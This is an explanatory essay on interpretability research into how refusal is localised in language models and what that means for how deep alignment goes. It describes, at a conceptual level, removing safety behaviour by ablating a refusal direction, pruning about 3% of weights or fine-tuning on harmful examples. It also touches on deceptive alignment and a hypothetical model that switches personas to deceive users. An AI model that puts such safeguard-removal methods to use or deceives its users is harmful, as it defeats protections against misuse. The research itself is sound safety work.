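# What the small size of safety components in language models says about how deep alignment goes

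## What is small, and what "shallow" means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, using patterns it learned from a large body of writing. Companies that offer these models as assistants want them to be useful without helping people do harm, and fitting a model's behaviour to such aims is called alignment. The most visible result is refusal, as when an aligned model declines to help with a fraud. Researchers have found several ways to remove refusal by changing something small inside a model while keeping most of its other abilities. They disagree about what the small size of these changes implies for alignment as a whole, partly because "small" and "shallow" each have several meanings.

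### From a request to a refusal

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and the other layers process the information at each position using simple units called neurons. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. A mid-sized model has billions of them, and training adjusts them. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts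 again.

Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so researchers often look for directions instead. The activations at one position can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and how far the point lies along the line can track some property of the text, such as whether a request is dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues use a related tool, "features", which are artificial units that often correspond to one recognisable concept.

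Training has two stages. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, and the result is a base model. Base models make poor assistants. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, notes that the original GPT-3 would often answer a factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example instructions with good responses. They then collect human or machine judgements of which of its answers are better, and adjust the weights towards the kind of answer that wins. The effect on refusal is large. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of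 them and the chat model to none. (Even the base model, then, failed to produce anything harmful about a third of the time.)

Lindsey and colleagues traced one refusal through Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The request was for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will write an advertisement for either substance alone, but the two together give off a toxic gas, so it has to connect them to detect the danger. In the general route they found, features for particular dangers activate features for harmful requests of any kind, which activate refusal features in deeper layers, which lead to the token "I", the start of "I apologize". The features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while those for harmful requests in general respond mainly to conversations between a user and an assistant. Lindsey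 and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many separate harms and that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, combines them into a general trigger for refusal. This is a hypothesis, and their method has limits. It works on a simplified stand-in for the model, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides refusal into steps in much the same way. The model has to understand the request, recognise that it is illegal and harmful, and write a refusal. Much of this is ordinary language comprehension. Anyone who measures "the part responsible for refusal" has to decide which of these steps to include.

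### Four quantities that go by the name of small

Wei and colleagues found that removing about 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing) from zero to over 90%. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only mildly. But they selected the weights that matter most for refusal and then excluded those that ordinary tasks also need, so the 3% leaves out whatever refusal shares with general language ability. Even 3% of a model with seven billion weights is about 200 million weights.

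In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each they found one direction whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition makes the model refuse harmless requests. Many neurons contribute to a direction and many layers can write to it, so "one direction" and "3% of the weights" measure different things. The number of directions also depends on which refusals are grouped together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 categories and reports geometrically distinct directions for them, although steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing too much.

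Post-training itself may also be a small change to the model. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 forum post that previewed the work of Arditi and colleagues, cites research suggesting that fine-tuning alters the weights little and mostly nudges machinery that already exists. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that developers can adapt a model by training an add-on with less than 1% as many parameters as the model itself. They also propose a stricter measure, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen score on a task:

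C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the score to reach, θ the model's weights, and P_θ a program P that can use those weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length of a program that reaches δ, so researchers look for short programs that work, each of which sets an upper limit on that minimum. For some tasks 151 kilobytes were enough, about the size of one image file. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the figure applies to safety only by analogy. Post-training also had a large effect in these experiments. Reaching the best scores with a base model could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

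The number of examples needed to undo refusal is also small. Qi and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples removed most of a Llama chat model's refusals. This shows how quickly training can change the behaviour, but not how many weights carry it, because a few examples can shift every weight in the model slightly. Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights, and fine-tuning still undid refusal unless the changes to the model were minor. They guess that training opened new pathways around the old ones. By contrast, Li and Kim (2026) found in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that freezing certain critical units preserved safety. They put the critical share at only 1.3 to 1.4% of a model's units. The disagreement is unresolved, but it is possible only because the number of weights that carry refusal and the number of examples that undo it are separate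 quantities.

### Senses of "shallow"

The suspicion that alignment is superficial predates most of these measurements. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. As evidence, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the examples showed the assistant rejecting all or part of a request. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

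The superficial alignment hypothesis was originally a claim about knowledge and style, and later writers extended it to safety. Li and Kim did so explicitly, proposing that safety training teaches a model already able to carry out harmful requests to choose between fulfilling and refusing them, and gives it a simple way to refuse. The original hypothesis has had a mixed reception. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that experiments like LIMA show only that superficial methods can achieve alignment to some degree, which leaves open how superficial alignment is. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that nobody had defined the hypothesis's main terms precisely enough to test it.

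"Shallow" has since taken on several meanings. Often it just means easy to remove. Qi and colleagues use it more precisely. They call alignment shallow if it changes the base model's output mainly over the first few tokens, enough to start a refusal, and deep if the model can recover after a harmful opening. Refusals do open with stock phrases; on their test set, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, still uses "shallow" in Qi and colleagues' sense.

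Other people who call refusal shallow mean that it responds to surface cues. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* gives the example of a prompt about hugging, where a feature for sexual content had the most influence on whether the model refused. Millière instead argues that post-training reinforces separate habits of being helpful, honest and harmless without giving the model any capacity to weigh these norms when they conflict. This criticism comes closest to the worry that refusal is unconnected to any other values a model has.

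Alignment can be shallow in one of these senses without being shallow in the others. The refusal of the bleach advertisement opens with stock words, yet a filter for dangerous products would have let the request through, since the model will advertise either product alone. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that refusal occurs at the start of an answer, but that activations still separate harmful from harmless content deep into a harmful answer, and more clearly as the answer gets longer, provided they are read at the marker tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Refusal was easy to remove, but the prompts that suppressed it could leave the harmfulness signal in place.

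A small number of units can be spread across a model's layers. Li and Kim compared aligned and unaligned versions of a Llama model and found that the aligned version's internal preference for the safe continuation appeared at every layer, including the earliest.

### Refusal, harm and values

Most of the evidence concerns refusal, which is only one kind of output. Researchers measure the harmfulness of an answer differently. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked the usual refusal phrases, so a useless or evasive reply counted as a safety failure. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the content was harmful. The forum post used both kinds of score.

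Refusal can also occur where there is no harm to avoid. Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning when the refusal direction was added to its activations, saying that this would be unethical. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport an unknown man plays, it refused because it lacked the information, apologising and saying it had no record of him. The forum post leaves open whether the direction represents "harm", "danger" or something with no human name.

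One reader of the post raised a more basic objection, arguing that doing what a user asks doesn't make a model misaligned, but at most puts it at odds with the policies of the company that trained it. One of the researchers replied that refusals matter for preventing misuse, for example by terrorists seeking weapons, but granted that they have little to do with the fear that models will deceive their developers. Another reader pointed out that a model with real responsibilities must be able to refuse people who lack the authority to ask, and must ignore commands planted in a web page it processes.

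The objection is right that if a model stops refusing and complies with more requests, that alone doesn't show whether it would also lie to its users or sabotage their work. But refusal is still relevant to alignment, because a model can be aligned with different things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates alignment with a person's instructions from alignment with intentions, preferences, interests and values. Removing refusal may make a model better aligned with instructions but less aligned with values. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues more generally that an intervention can promote alignment under one conception and work against it under another.

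### Two readings of the small component

Some accounts hold that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its underlying representations. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), treats these accounts as unsettled hypotheses that are specific to particular models and interventions.

On the add-on reading, the safety component is small because alignment is a separate control added to a largely unchanged model. Without that control, the model would behave much as if it had never had safety training.

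On the integration reading, the component is small because it efficiently draws on values that the model represents widely. Removing it would disconnect those values from refusal, but they would remain in the model and could still shape other behaviour.

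## Two explanations and what each predicts

In both the add-on reading and the integration reading, something small controls refusal. The readings differ in how much of the rest of the model it draws on. Comparing them requires a measure of what post-training has to supply and what the base model already supplies. The closest available measure is task complexity, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed.

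### Task complexity with and without the model

In their definition a task consists of a set of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, a probability for each input, and a function that scores the answers. When the program has no model to call on, the complexity of the task at a target score δ is simply:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved school mathematics problems from scratch would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate, so its length is presumably enormous. A program that can call on a model's weights θ may leave nearly all of that to the model, and the conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) may be tiny. The difference between the two is the information the model holds about the task:

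I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis says that many tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for what counts as short, so they plot program length against score instead.

The programs took three forms. The shortest contained a compressed prompt, with a few examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Longer ones contained compressed training data, which the program used to fine-tune the model before answering. The longest contained a small set of extra weights. The measured length included the script and its data, but not standard software libraries or the search that produced the program.

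Three base models, with between 3 and 32 billion weights, solved at most 29.6% of the mathematics problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly the length of a paragraph of text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised a 7-billion-weight model from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of similarity to human translations. Instruction following required larger programs. The models reached their best scores only with about 1.25 megabytes, which is still far less than the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

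Before post-training, the 7-billion-weight model needed a program of about 5 million bits (some 600 kilobytes) to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million bits to reach its best score on instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe the length now needed as less than a kilobyte. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models' post-training included practice material for both tasks, so the researchers also ran the comparison on two other tasks.

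The last figure is the amount of instruction still needed after post-training has put the rest into the weights. Post-training's own contribution on these tasks is a separate quantity and could be megabytes in size.

Counting altered weights can also overstate how much fine-tuning adds. Other researchers had compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per weight and took this as evidence that fine-tuning adds little. For a model with 3 billion weights, that is still 3 billion bits, while the largest training set in these experiments was about 30 million bits. A program that contains the training data and repeats the fine-tuning is therefore about a hundredth as long as one that stores the changed weights.

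Nobody can yet estimate C(T_δ), the complexity without the model, well enough to calculate I. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that researchers could one day use I to measure how much releasing a model's weights helps someone carry out a dangerous task. For now, they write "adapted" where others write "aligned" to keep their claim separate from the one about safety.

### What ten bits can do

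Suppose someone found a very short program that turned a base model into one that refuses harmful requests. The program could be a simple filter, or it could be a brief instruction to use something rich that the model already contains.

Imagine a machine that stores 1,024 characters, each described in a megabyte of text that covers how the character talks, what it knows, whom it would help and what it would refuse to do. A ten-bit number is enough to pick any one of them, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Number 613 might be a conscientious nurse. Setting the ten bits to 613 selects the nurse's whole megabyte of description, so the machine declines to help poison someone, and it also explains medicines patiently and admits when it isn't sure.

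Another machine might have only one character, who will do anything, and a list of 1,024 topics. A ten-bit number picks the one topic the character won't discuss. This instruction is the same length as the nurse's, but it works as a filter.

Erasing the ten bits removes the safe behaviour from either machine, so changing them to another number is more informative. A new number changes the voice, opinions and honesty together in the machine with the library, but only the forbidden topic in the machine with the list.

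The value of I wouldn't settle the matter either. It would be about 8 million bits for the nurse, since a program without the library would have to describe her in full. But it could be just as large for the filter if the forbidden topic is something like fraud, because recognising fraud in any wording takes a lot of knowledge about language and people. Task complexity measures how much the model contributes, not how many kinds of behaviour the short program affects.

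The instruction is also shorter when the wanted character is more common. Selecting a type that makes up a share p of the library takes log₂(1/p) bits, so one character in 1,024 takes ten bits and one in eight takes three. If the pretraining text is full of helpful, decent professionals, post-training may need to add very little to get one, even if the model's representation of such a person is elaborate.

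### Safety as a choice between two answers

Li and Kim make the best case for the add-on reading, although they don't use that name. They start from a difficulty with the original superficial alignment hypothesis. When a model fails at a mathematics problem, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the right way to set out its reasoning. Harmful requests avoid this difficulty because a model that carries one out must already have the knowledge and reasoning it requires. Safety training therefore doesn't need to teach either.

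Safety training then has to teach the model only to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and give it a set of refusals to use. Refusals are much alike, whereas helpful answers have to satisfy a wide range of preferences. Li and Kim therefore describe safety training as an implicit yes-or-no classification task. If that is right, a small number of units should be able to do this task, and the share they measured, just over 1%, suggests that they can.

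Li and Kim's direct evidence for the choice is that aligned models internally prefer safe continuations. They compared a model's activations on a harmful request alone with its activations on the same request followed by the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer, and checked which were closer. The unaligned versions, which they had trained only to follow instructions, showed no strong preference for refusal. This fits the hypothesis, but Li and Kim call the evidence necessary but not sufficient, since safety training may also make subtler changes that their account leaves out.

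Li and Kim came close to building an add-on. They took a base model, found the 20% of its units that seemed to contribute least, and trained only those on examples of instructions and answers. The resulting model did at least as well on a test of helpfulness as a fully retrained model, though it gained less on a broad test of knowledge. So general alignment can fit into spare capacity. However, the training data concerned helpfulness, and Li and Kim infer that safety would fit too because it is part of alignment.

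The weak point in the argument is its assumption that a simple choice has a simple basis. A court's verdict is also one of two words, but the reasoning behind it can be complex. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to advertise bleach with ammonia was a choice between answering and declining, but it required some knowledge of chemistry. Li and Kim's results leave room for a complex basis. They class most units in an aligned model as serving both safety and ordinary tasks, call the two deeply intertwined, and write that safety relies on a small set of units but is not constructed by them.

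Li and Kim also found that ordinary post-training, unlike their experiment, leaves most redundant units redundant and gives units that already did ordinary work a role in safety too. That looks like integration, but it partly follows from how they labelled the units. The base model had no safety training, so they sorted its units only into useful and redundant ones, and none could count as serving safety beforehand. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that, in the wider literature, finding localised components supports the idea that some refusal is modular but doesn't show that safety as a whole is an appended filter.

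### Safety as part of a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the fullest case for the integration reading in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on a research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, because predicting how a speech, a novel or a forum thread continues requires predicting the people in it, including what they believe and want. Post-training then draws out and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. If they are right, the Assistant refuses a request because of who it is, as a person might.

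The forum copy of the post, *the persona selection model*, describes post-training as a kind of statistical updating. After pretraining the model has many hypotheses about what sort of character the Assistant is. Each training example pairs an input x with an answer y, and it raises the weight of the characters likely to give that answer and lowers the weight of the rest. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

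P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

The library of 1,024 characters shows how quickly training can select one of them. Suppose all the characters are equally likely at first, and each training example is twice as likely to come from the nurse as from any other character. Each example then provides one bit of evidence for her. After ten examples, the nurse is about as likely as all the others combined, and after twenty, her probability is about 99.9%. The model then takes on all of her behavior, including refusals that no example covered. By the same arithmetic, a modest number of examples that suit another character can displace her. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence probably doesn't support the strict view that fine-tuning consists only of this kind of updating.

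A related argument from online debates about alignment doesn't depend on characters. If a base model already represents human values well, along with the idea of deferring to people, the simplest way for training to produce good answers is to link those representations to the output. A model that only pretended to share the values would also need a goal of its own, an awareness that it was in training, and the skill to plan around that training. On this argument, the safety component is small because it only has to connect what the model already represents to its output.

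Some interpretability findings support the claim that post-training reuses what the base model already has. A set of features learned from a base model usually works on its post-trained version too. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active in ordinary text where people show those traits, and adding these features to the Assistant's activations makes it show the same traits. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

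*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read the emotional content of a text from a base model's activations as accurately as from a tuned model's, although tuning had rearranged how the model encoded it. This shows that the information was available before post-training, but not that the Assistant's conduct depends on it. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may find representations left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make reuse look more complete than it is.

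The most common objection to the integration reading is that a model can understand values without caring about them, just as a novelist can write a convincing saint without being one. Hardly anyone disputes that a capable model will know what people want. Some critics go further and apply a demanding test, arguing that a model hasn't internalised its values if a cleverly written prompt can switch it into a harmful mode, as happens with current models.

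Most people's values would give way under enough pressure or re-education, and we don't conclude that those people have no values. Still, the objection shows that a model can represent a value well without being reliably governed by it.

The short link may also point to the wrong thing. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (SGD is the standard method for training neural networks) considers models that pursue their developers' objective through a pointer to it. Very few possible pointers pick out that objective robustly. In the library, 1,023 of the 1,024 numbers belong to characters other than the nurse, and some of those characters would give the same answers as the nurse in training but act differently later.

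Telling a model to play a character also doesn't guarantee that it will act like that character. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested six models playing characters in simulated stories, with 2,824 decisions for each model, and compared each choice with what the same model did without the persona. The choices were often the same. One character's description placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint, yet the model made the same reversal in the story with and without that description. A character could describe its persona accurately in an interview and still act as the model did by default. These characters were set up by a prompt and were not the Assistant, so the result doesn't refute the persona selection model. It may even suggest that the default character is deeply ingrained. But it weakens the assumption that a brief instruction is enough to produce a whole character.

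### How much of a model its persona explains

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the exact format for calling a software tool, and a model can drop out of character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, stresses that post-training shifts weight towards the Assistant without eliminating the other personas. Other possible influences matter here because a small safety component could lie outside the character altogether.

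Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims of its own. A relaxed version of this view allows light additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking. At the other end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Between the two they place a "router", a simple mechanism that decides which character appears.

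A router can give a system a trait that none of its characters has. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives its users even though neither character is dishonest. A router for refusal would be small, like a filter, but it would work by changing which character answers.

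The behaviour of post-trained models outside conversations gives some evidence for both explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if it came from a computer file, much as a base model would. This fits the idea of a largely unchanged model with an assistant on top. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, also outside a conversation, it always changed the subject.

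A coin-flip experiment is harder to explain with a filter. The model had to predict the result of a coin flip in text written in the user's voice, which said that heads would lead to one task for the model and tails to another. In one case heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants it tended to favor whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. Neither "heads" nor "tails" is harmful, so a filter on harmful output would have nothing to block. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes, but they note that a shoggoth with the same preferences would behave this way too.

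Post-training creates some new representations. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concern refusal, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that structure a conversation. So refusal may come partly from post-training, even though most of the model's character comes from pretraining. But the percentage doesn't measure how much the new features matter, and Marks and colleagues say they don't know whether these features extend the Assistant or amount to learning from scratch.

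There are two general reasons to expect the persona to explain a lot. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and training tends to adapt existing machinery before it builds new machinery. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training, though they saw no drop in the persona model's usefulness during 2025.

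*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts that current models acquire human values through a pointer to a persona, which is mostly a model of a type of human. But it argues that some of what a reasoning model does, such as proposing two answers and comparing them, has nothing to do with character. The persona affects which answers come up and which one is chosen, but heavy training on mathematics and programming may reshape the process itself in ways that no human character would have developed. One commenter replied that traits strengthened throughout training would probably persist as the model became more capable.

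### Where the predictions differ

A critic of the persona selection model complained that it is too easy to fit to results after the fact. The critic argued that if narrow training on insecure code had not produced broad misconduct, the model's supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. One of the researchers answered that the code looked worse than careless, and the critic conceded that some other results were harder to explain away. The complaint is still a good reason to write down in advance what each explanation predicts.

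Both readings predict that a small edit can remove refusal, so easy removal doesn't help us choose between them. The edit works on the add-on reading because refusal is all there was to remove, and on the integration reading because it cuts a short link or changes a short instruction. If easy removal has a 90% probability under each reading, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the observation provides log₂(1), or zero, bits of evidence, however often researchers repeat it. Other observations can favour one reading over the other.

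| Question | Add-on reading | Integration reading |
|---|---|---|
| What does the component respond to? | Surface signs of a forbidden request, or a bare choice between answering and refusing | Harm as the model represents it generally, including unfamiliar kinds and harm outside users' requests |
| What else changes when someone removes it? | The model acts like one trained to follow instructions but never trained for safety | Refusal stops, but the values still show elsewhere, for example in warnings or honesty |
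| Did it exist before post-training? | No, or only as a trace | Yes, or at least its main ingredients did |
| Does a small edit change one behaviour or many? | One, namely refusal | Many, if the edit reaches the shared values or changes which character the model plays |
| Do other abilities look equally small? | No, safety is unusually small and separate | Yes, small components also control other rich abilities |
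| Does different training change the result? | Training can strengthen the control, but it stays easy to separate | Training that ties refusal to the rest of the character makes it harder to separate |

The integration reading predicts different results depending on where an edit falls. Cutting the link between the nurse's values and her refusals leaves her other conduct alone, while changing the number that selects her replaces her with someone else and so can change a great deal. A researcher who wants to test the reading therefore has to say beforehand which of these an intervention is supposed to do, or any outcome will fit.

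A model that has lost its refusals may still identify poison as dangerous, but a base model can do that too, so this is consistent with the add-on reading. It is more useful to compare the edited model with one that learned to follow instructions without any safety training, like the unaligned versions that Li and Kim built. If the edited model still gives more warnings or lies less than that one, safety training changed more than refusal.

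The question of whether a behaviour existed before post-training also needs care, because almost any behaviour has ingredients in the base model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) narrows this question to how much of a post-trained model's behaviour researchers can understand by interrogating the base model. Its test case is an assistant with a hidden instruction to work a love of owls into its answers. The corresponding test for safety is whether something in the base model predicts what the assistant will refuse, beyond the fact that both were trained on text about crime.

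The two readings could also each be right about a different part of alignment. The operating-system view with a filter describes such a case, in which the character comes from pretraining and post-training adds a light control. If refusal is that control, removing it would leave the Assistant's tone, honesty and preferences mostly unchanged, while interventions on the character itself would change many of these together. Most experiments measure little besides refusal, so they could repeatedly support the add-on explanation without testing the character.

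## Removing the weights behind refusal

Wei and colleagues wanted to explain why refusal breaks so easily. They suspected that only a few of a model's weights serve safety and nothing else, so they looked for such weights in Meta's Llama 2 chat models and set them to zero. The 3% figure comes from this experiment, and its implications for the add-on and integration readings depend on how they chose the weights.

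### Scoring and subtracting

The ideal test would be to remove one weight, see whether the model still refuses, put the weight back and try the next. With billions of weights that would take far too long, so Wei and colleagues estimated the effect of each removal instead. One of their scores uses the loss L(x), a number that is high when the model finds a given answer improbable. If x is a harmful request paired with a refusal, a low loss means that the model is inclined to refuse. The score of a weight w is:

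I(w) = average over x of | w · ∂L(x)/∂w |

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by w gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight went to zero, so a weight of 0.02 with a derivative of 5 scores 0.1. Wei and colleagues scored each weight twice, once on refusals and once on good answers to ordinary requests. They then took the top of each ranking and subtracted one group from the other:

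S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

Here S_safety(q) is the q% of weights that score highest for refusal, and S_utility(p) is the p% that score highest for ordinary tasks. The minus sign removes any weight that is in both groups, leaving weights that matter a lot for refusal and much less for ordinary tasks.

The scores are crude. They rate each weight on its own, although the researchers removed millions at once. The formula also ignores the sign of the product, so a weight that works against refusal can score as high as one that supports it. The scores therefore only identify candidates, and removing those weights tests whether refusal depends on them.

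Wei and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment on "ranks". A model stores its weights in large tables, and each table is equivalent to a sum of simpler tables, called ranks. Each rank responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. A typical table in the 7-billion-weight model has 4,096 ranks. The researchers took the ranks that mattered for refusal and removed only the part of each that was perpendicular to the ranks ordinary tasks need.

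Removing 2.41% of the weights from the 7-billion-weight model raised attack success on plain harmful requests from zero to 92%, and removing 1.72% from the 13-billion-weight model raised it to 96%. Removing ranks was less effective. With at most 2.5% of its ranks removed, the smaller model answered about 70% of plain harmful requests, and attack success passed 90% only when the testers also used tricks designed to defeat refusal.

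The loss of ordinary ability was mild but not negligible. Average accuracy on six standard tests of reading and common sense fell from 0.58 to 0.51 in the run that removed 2.41% of the weights. Three of those tests offer two possible answers and the others usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.38. The model therefore lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Removing ranks did less damage, with accuracy staying between 0.57 and 0.59.

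### What the subtraction leaves out

Wei and colleagues also tried removing the weights that scored highest for refusal without subtracting anything. The model stopped refusing, but its accuracy dropped to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Removing just the single most important rank for refusal lowered accuracy to 0.38. The researchers suggest that these removals damage the model's ability to write grammatical text and that refusal fails as a consequence. (Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so their test would have counted it as a successful attack.)

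Many of the weights that matter most for refusal also matter for ordinary tasks. This control shows why it is important that the 3% leaves those shared weights out.

Suppose a toy model has 1,000 weights, and we list the 50 that matter most for refusal. If we count all 50 as the "safety region", it is 5% of the model. If we remove the 26 that are also among the top 50 weights for ordinary tasks, 24 remain, or 2.4%. To protect ordinary ability more strictly, we could instead remove any that are among the top 200 weights for ordinary tasks. If 40 of the 50 are, the region shrinks to 10 weights, or 1%. The size of the region changes even though the model is the same in all three cases and refusal depends on the same weights.

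When Wei and colleagues made the subtraction slightly stricter but kept the same refusal list, the region shrank from 2.41% to 2.10% of the weights. Attack success on plain requests fell from 92% to 70%, and accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.53. The less strict subtraction had already removed about half of the refusal list.

If you subtract everything an ordinary driver knows from what a taxi driver knows, you are left mostly with the meter and the fares. A taxi business can't run without them, but a taxi driver also has to know how to drive. We would likewise expect a small remainder for refusal on both the add-on reading, where there is little to find, and the integration reading, where refusal shares most of what it uses with other abilities.

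But the control doesn't establish the integration reading either. The shared weights could carry values, as that reading requires, or just the grammar and vocabulary that any English sentence needs. Wei and colleagues' explanation of the collapse points to grammar. A filter added to a model would also need the model's grammar to write "I cannot help with that".

Wei and colleagues filtered everything related to safety out of their ordinary examples. A weight that carried a broad concern for people's welfare, but rarely affected answers about recipes or spreadsheets, could therefore survive the subtraction and count as serving safety alone. They measured only refusal and performance on the six ability tests, so they couldn't have detected the loss of such a concern.

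Scoring the weights on only the opening words of refusals, such as an apology, identified the critical weights about as well as scoring them on whole refusals. This suggests that the method mostly finds the weights that start a refusal, which fits the idea that refusal is a simple choice between two openings.

Wei and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head, a separate unit inside an attention layer, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. In the smaller model, around half of the 1,024 classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and the worst was 78% accurate. Yet removing the heads with the best classifiers stopped refusal less effectively than removing the weights left by the subtraction. So information about harm was spread across much of the model, while the part that controlled only refusal was small, which is roughly what the integration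 reading predicts. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections, and the classifiers may have picked up differences in wording or topic.

### Other units, other counts

Li and Kim later repeated the search, removing whole neurons and similar units rather than single weights. They sorted a chat model's units into those that serve only safety, only utility, both or neither. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, they classed 1.3% of units as serving only safety and about 70% as serving both.

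Removing the 1.3% raised attack success from 18% to 84% on requests without a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Accuracy on ordinary tests fell by only about one point. With a system prompt, attack success rose only from 3% to 19%, so the model could still refuse most harmful requests without its safety-only units. This didn't hold for Llama 3, where the same kind of removal raised attack success to 80% even with the system prompt.

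Li and Kim's method has the same weakness as the original, because the size of the safety-only group depends on the cutoffs they chose. They chose them by trying different values and watching what happened to safety and utility. They describe the shared units as mainly supplying general knowledge that both kinds of task need. If that is right, the 70% is no more evidence of shared values than the shared grammar was.

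In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller region. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix and selected only those that strongly affected the model's activations on every harmful request they tried. Disabling about 0.5% of neurons, chosen this way, raised the average attack success rate in the Llama 2 chat model from 4% to 87%. Disabling the same number at random raised it only to 6%.

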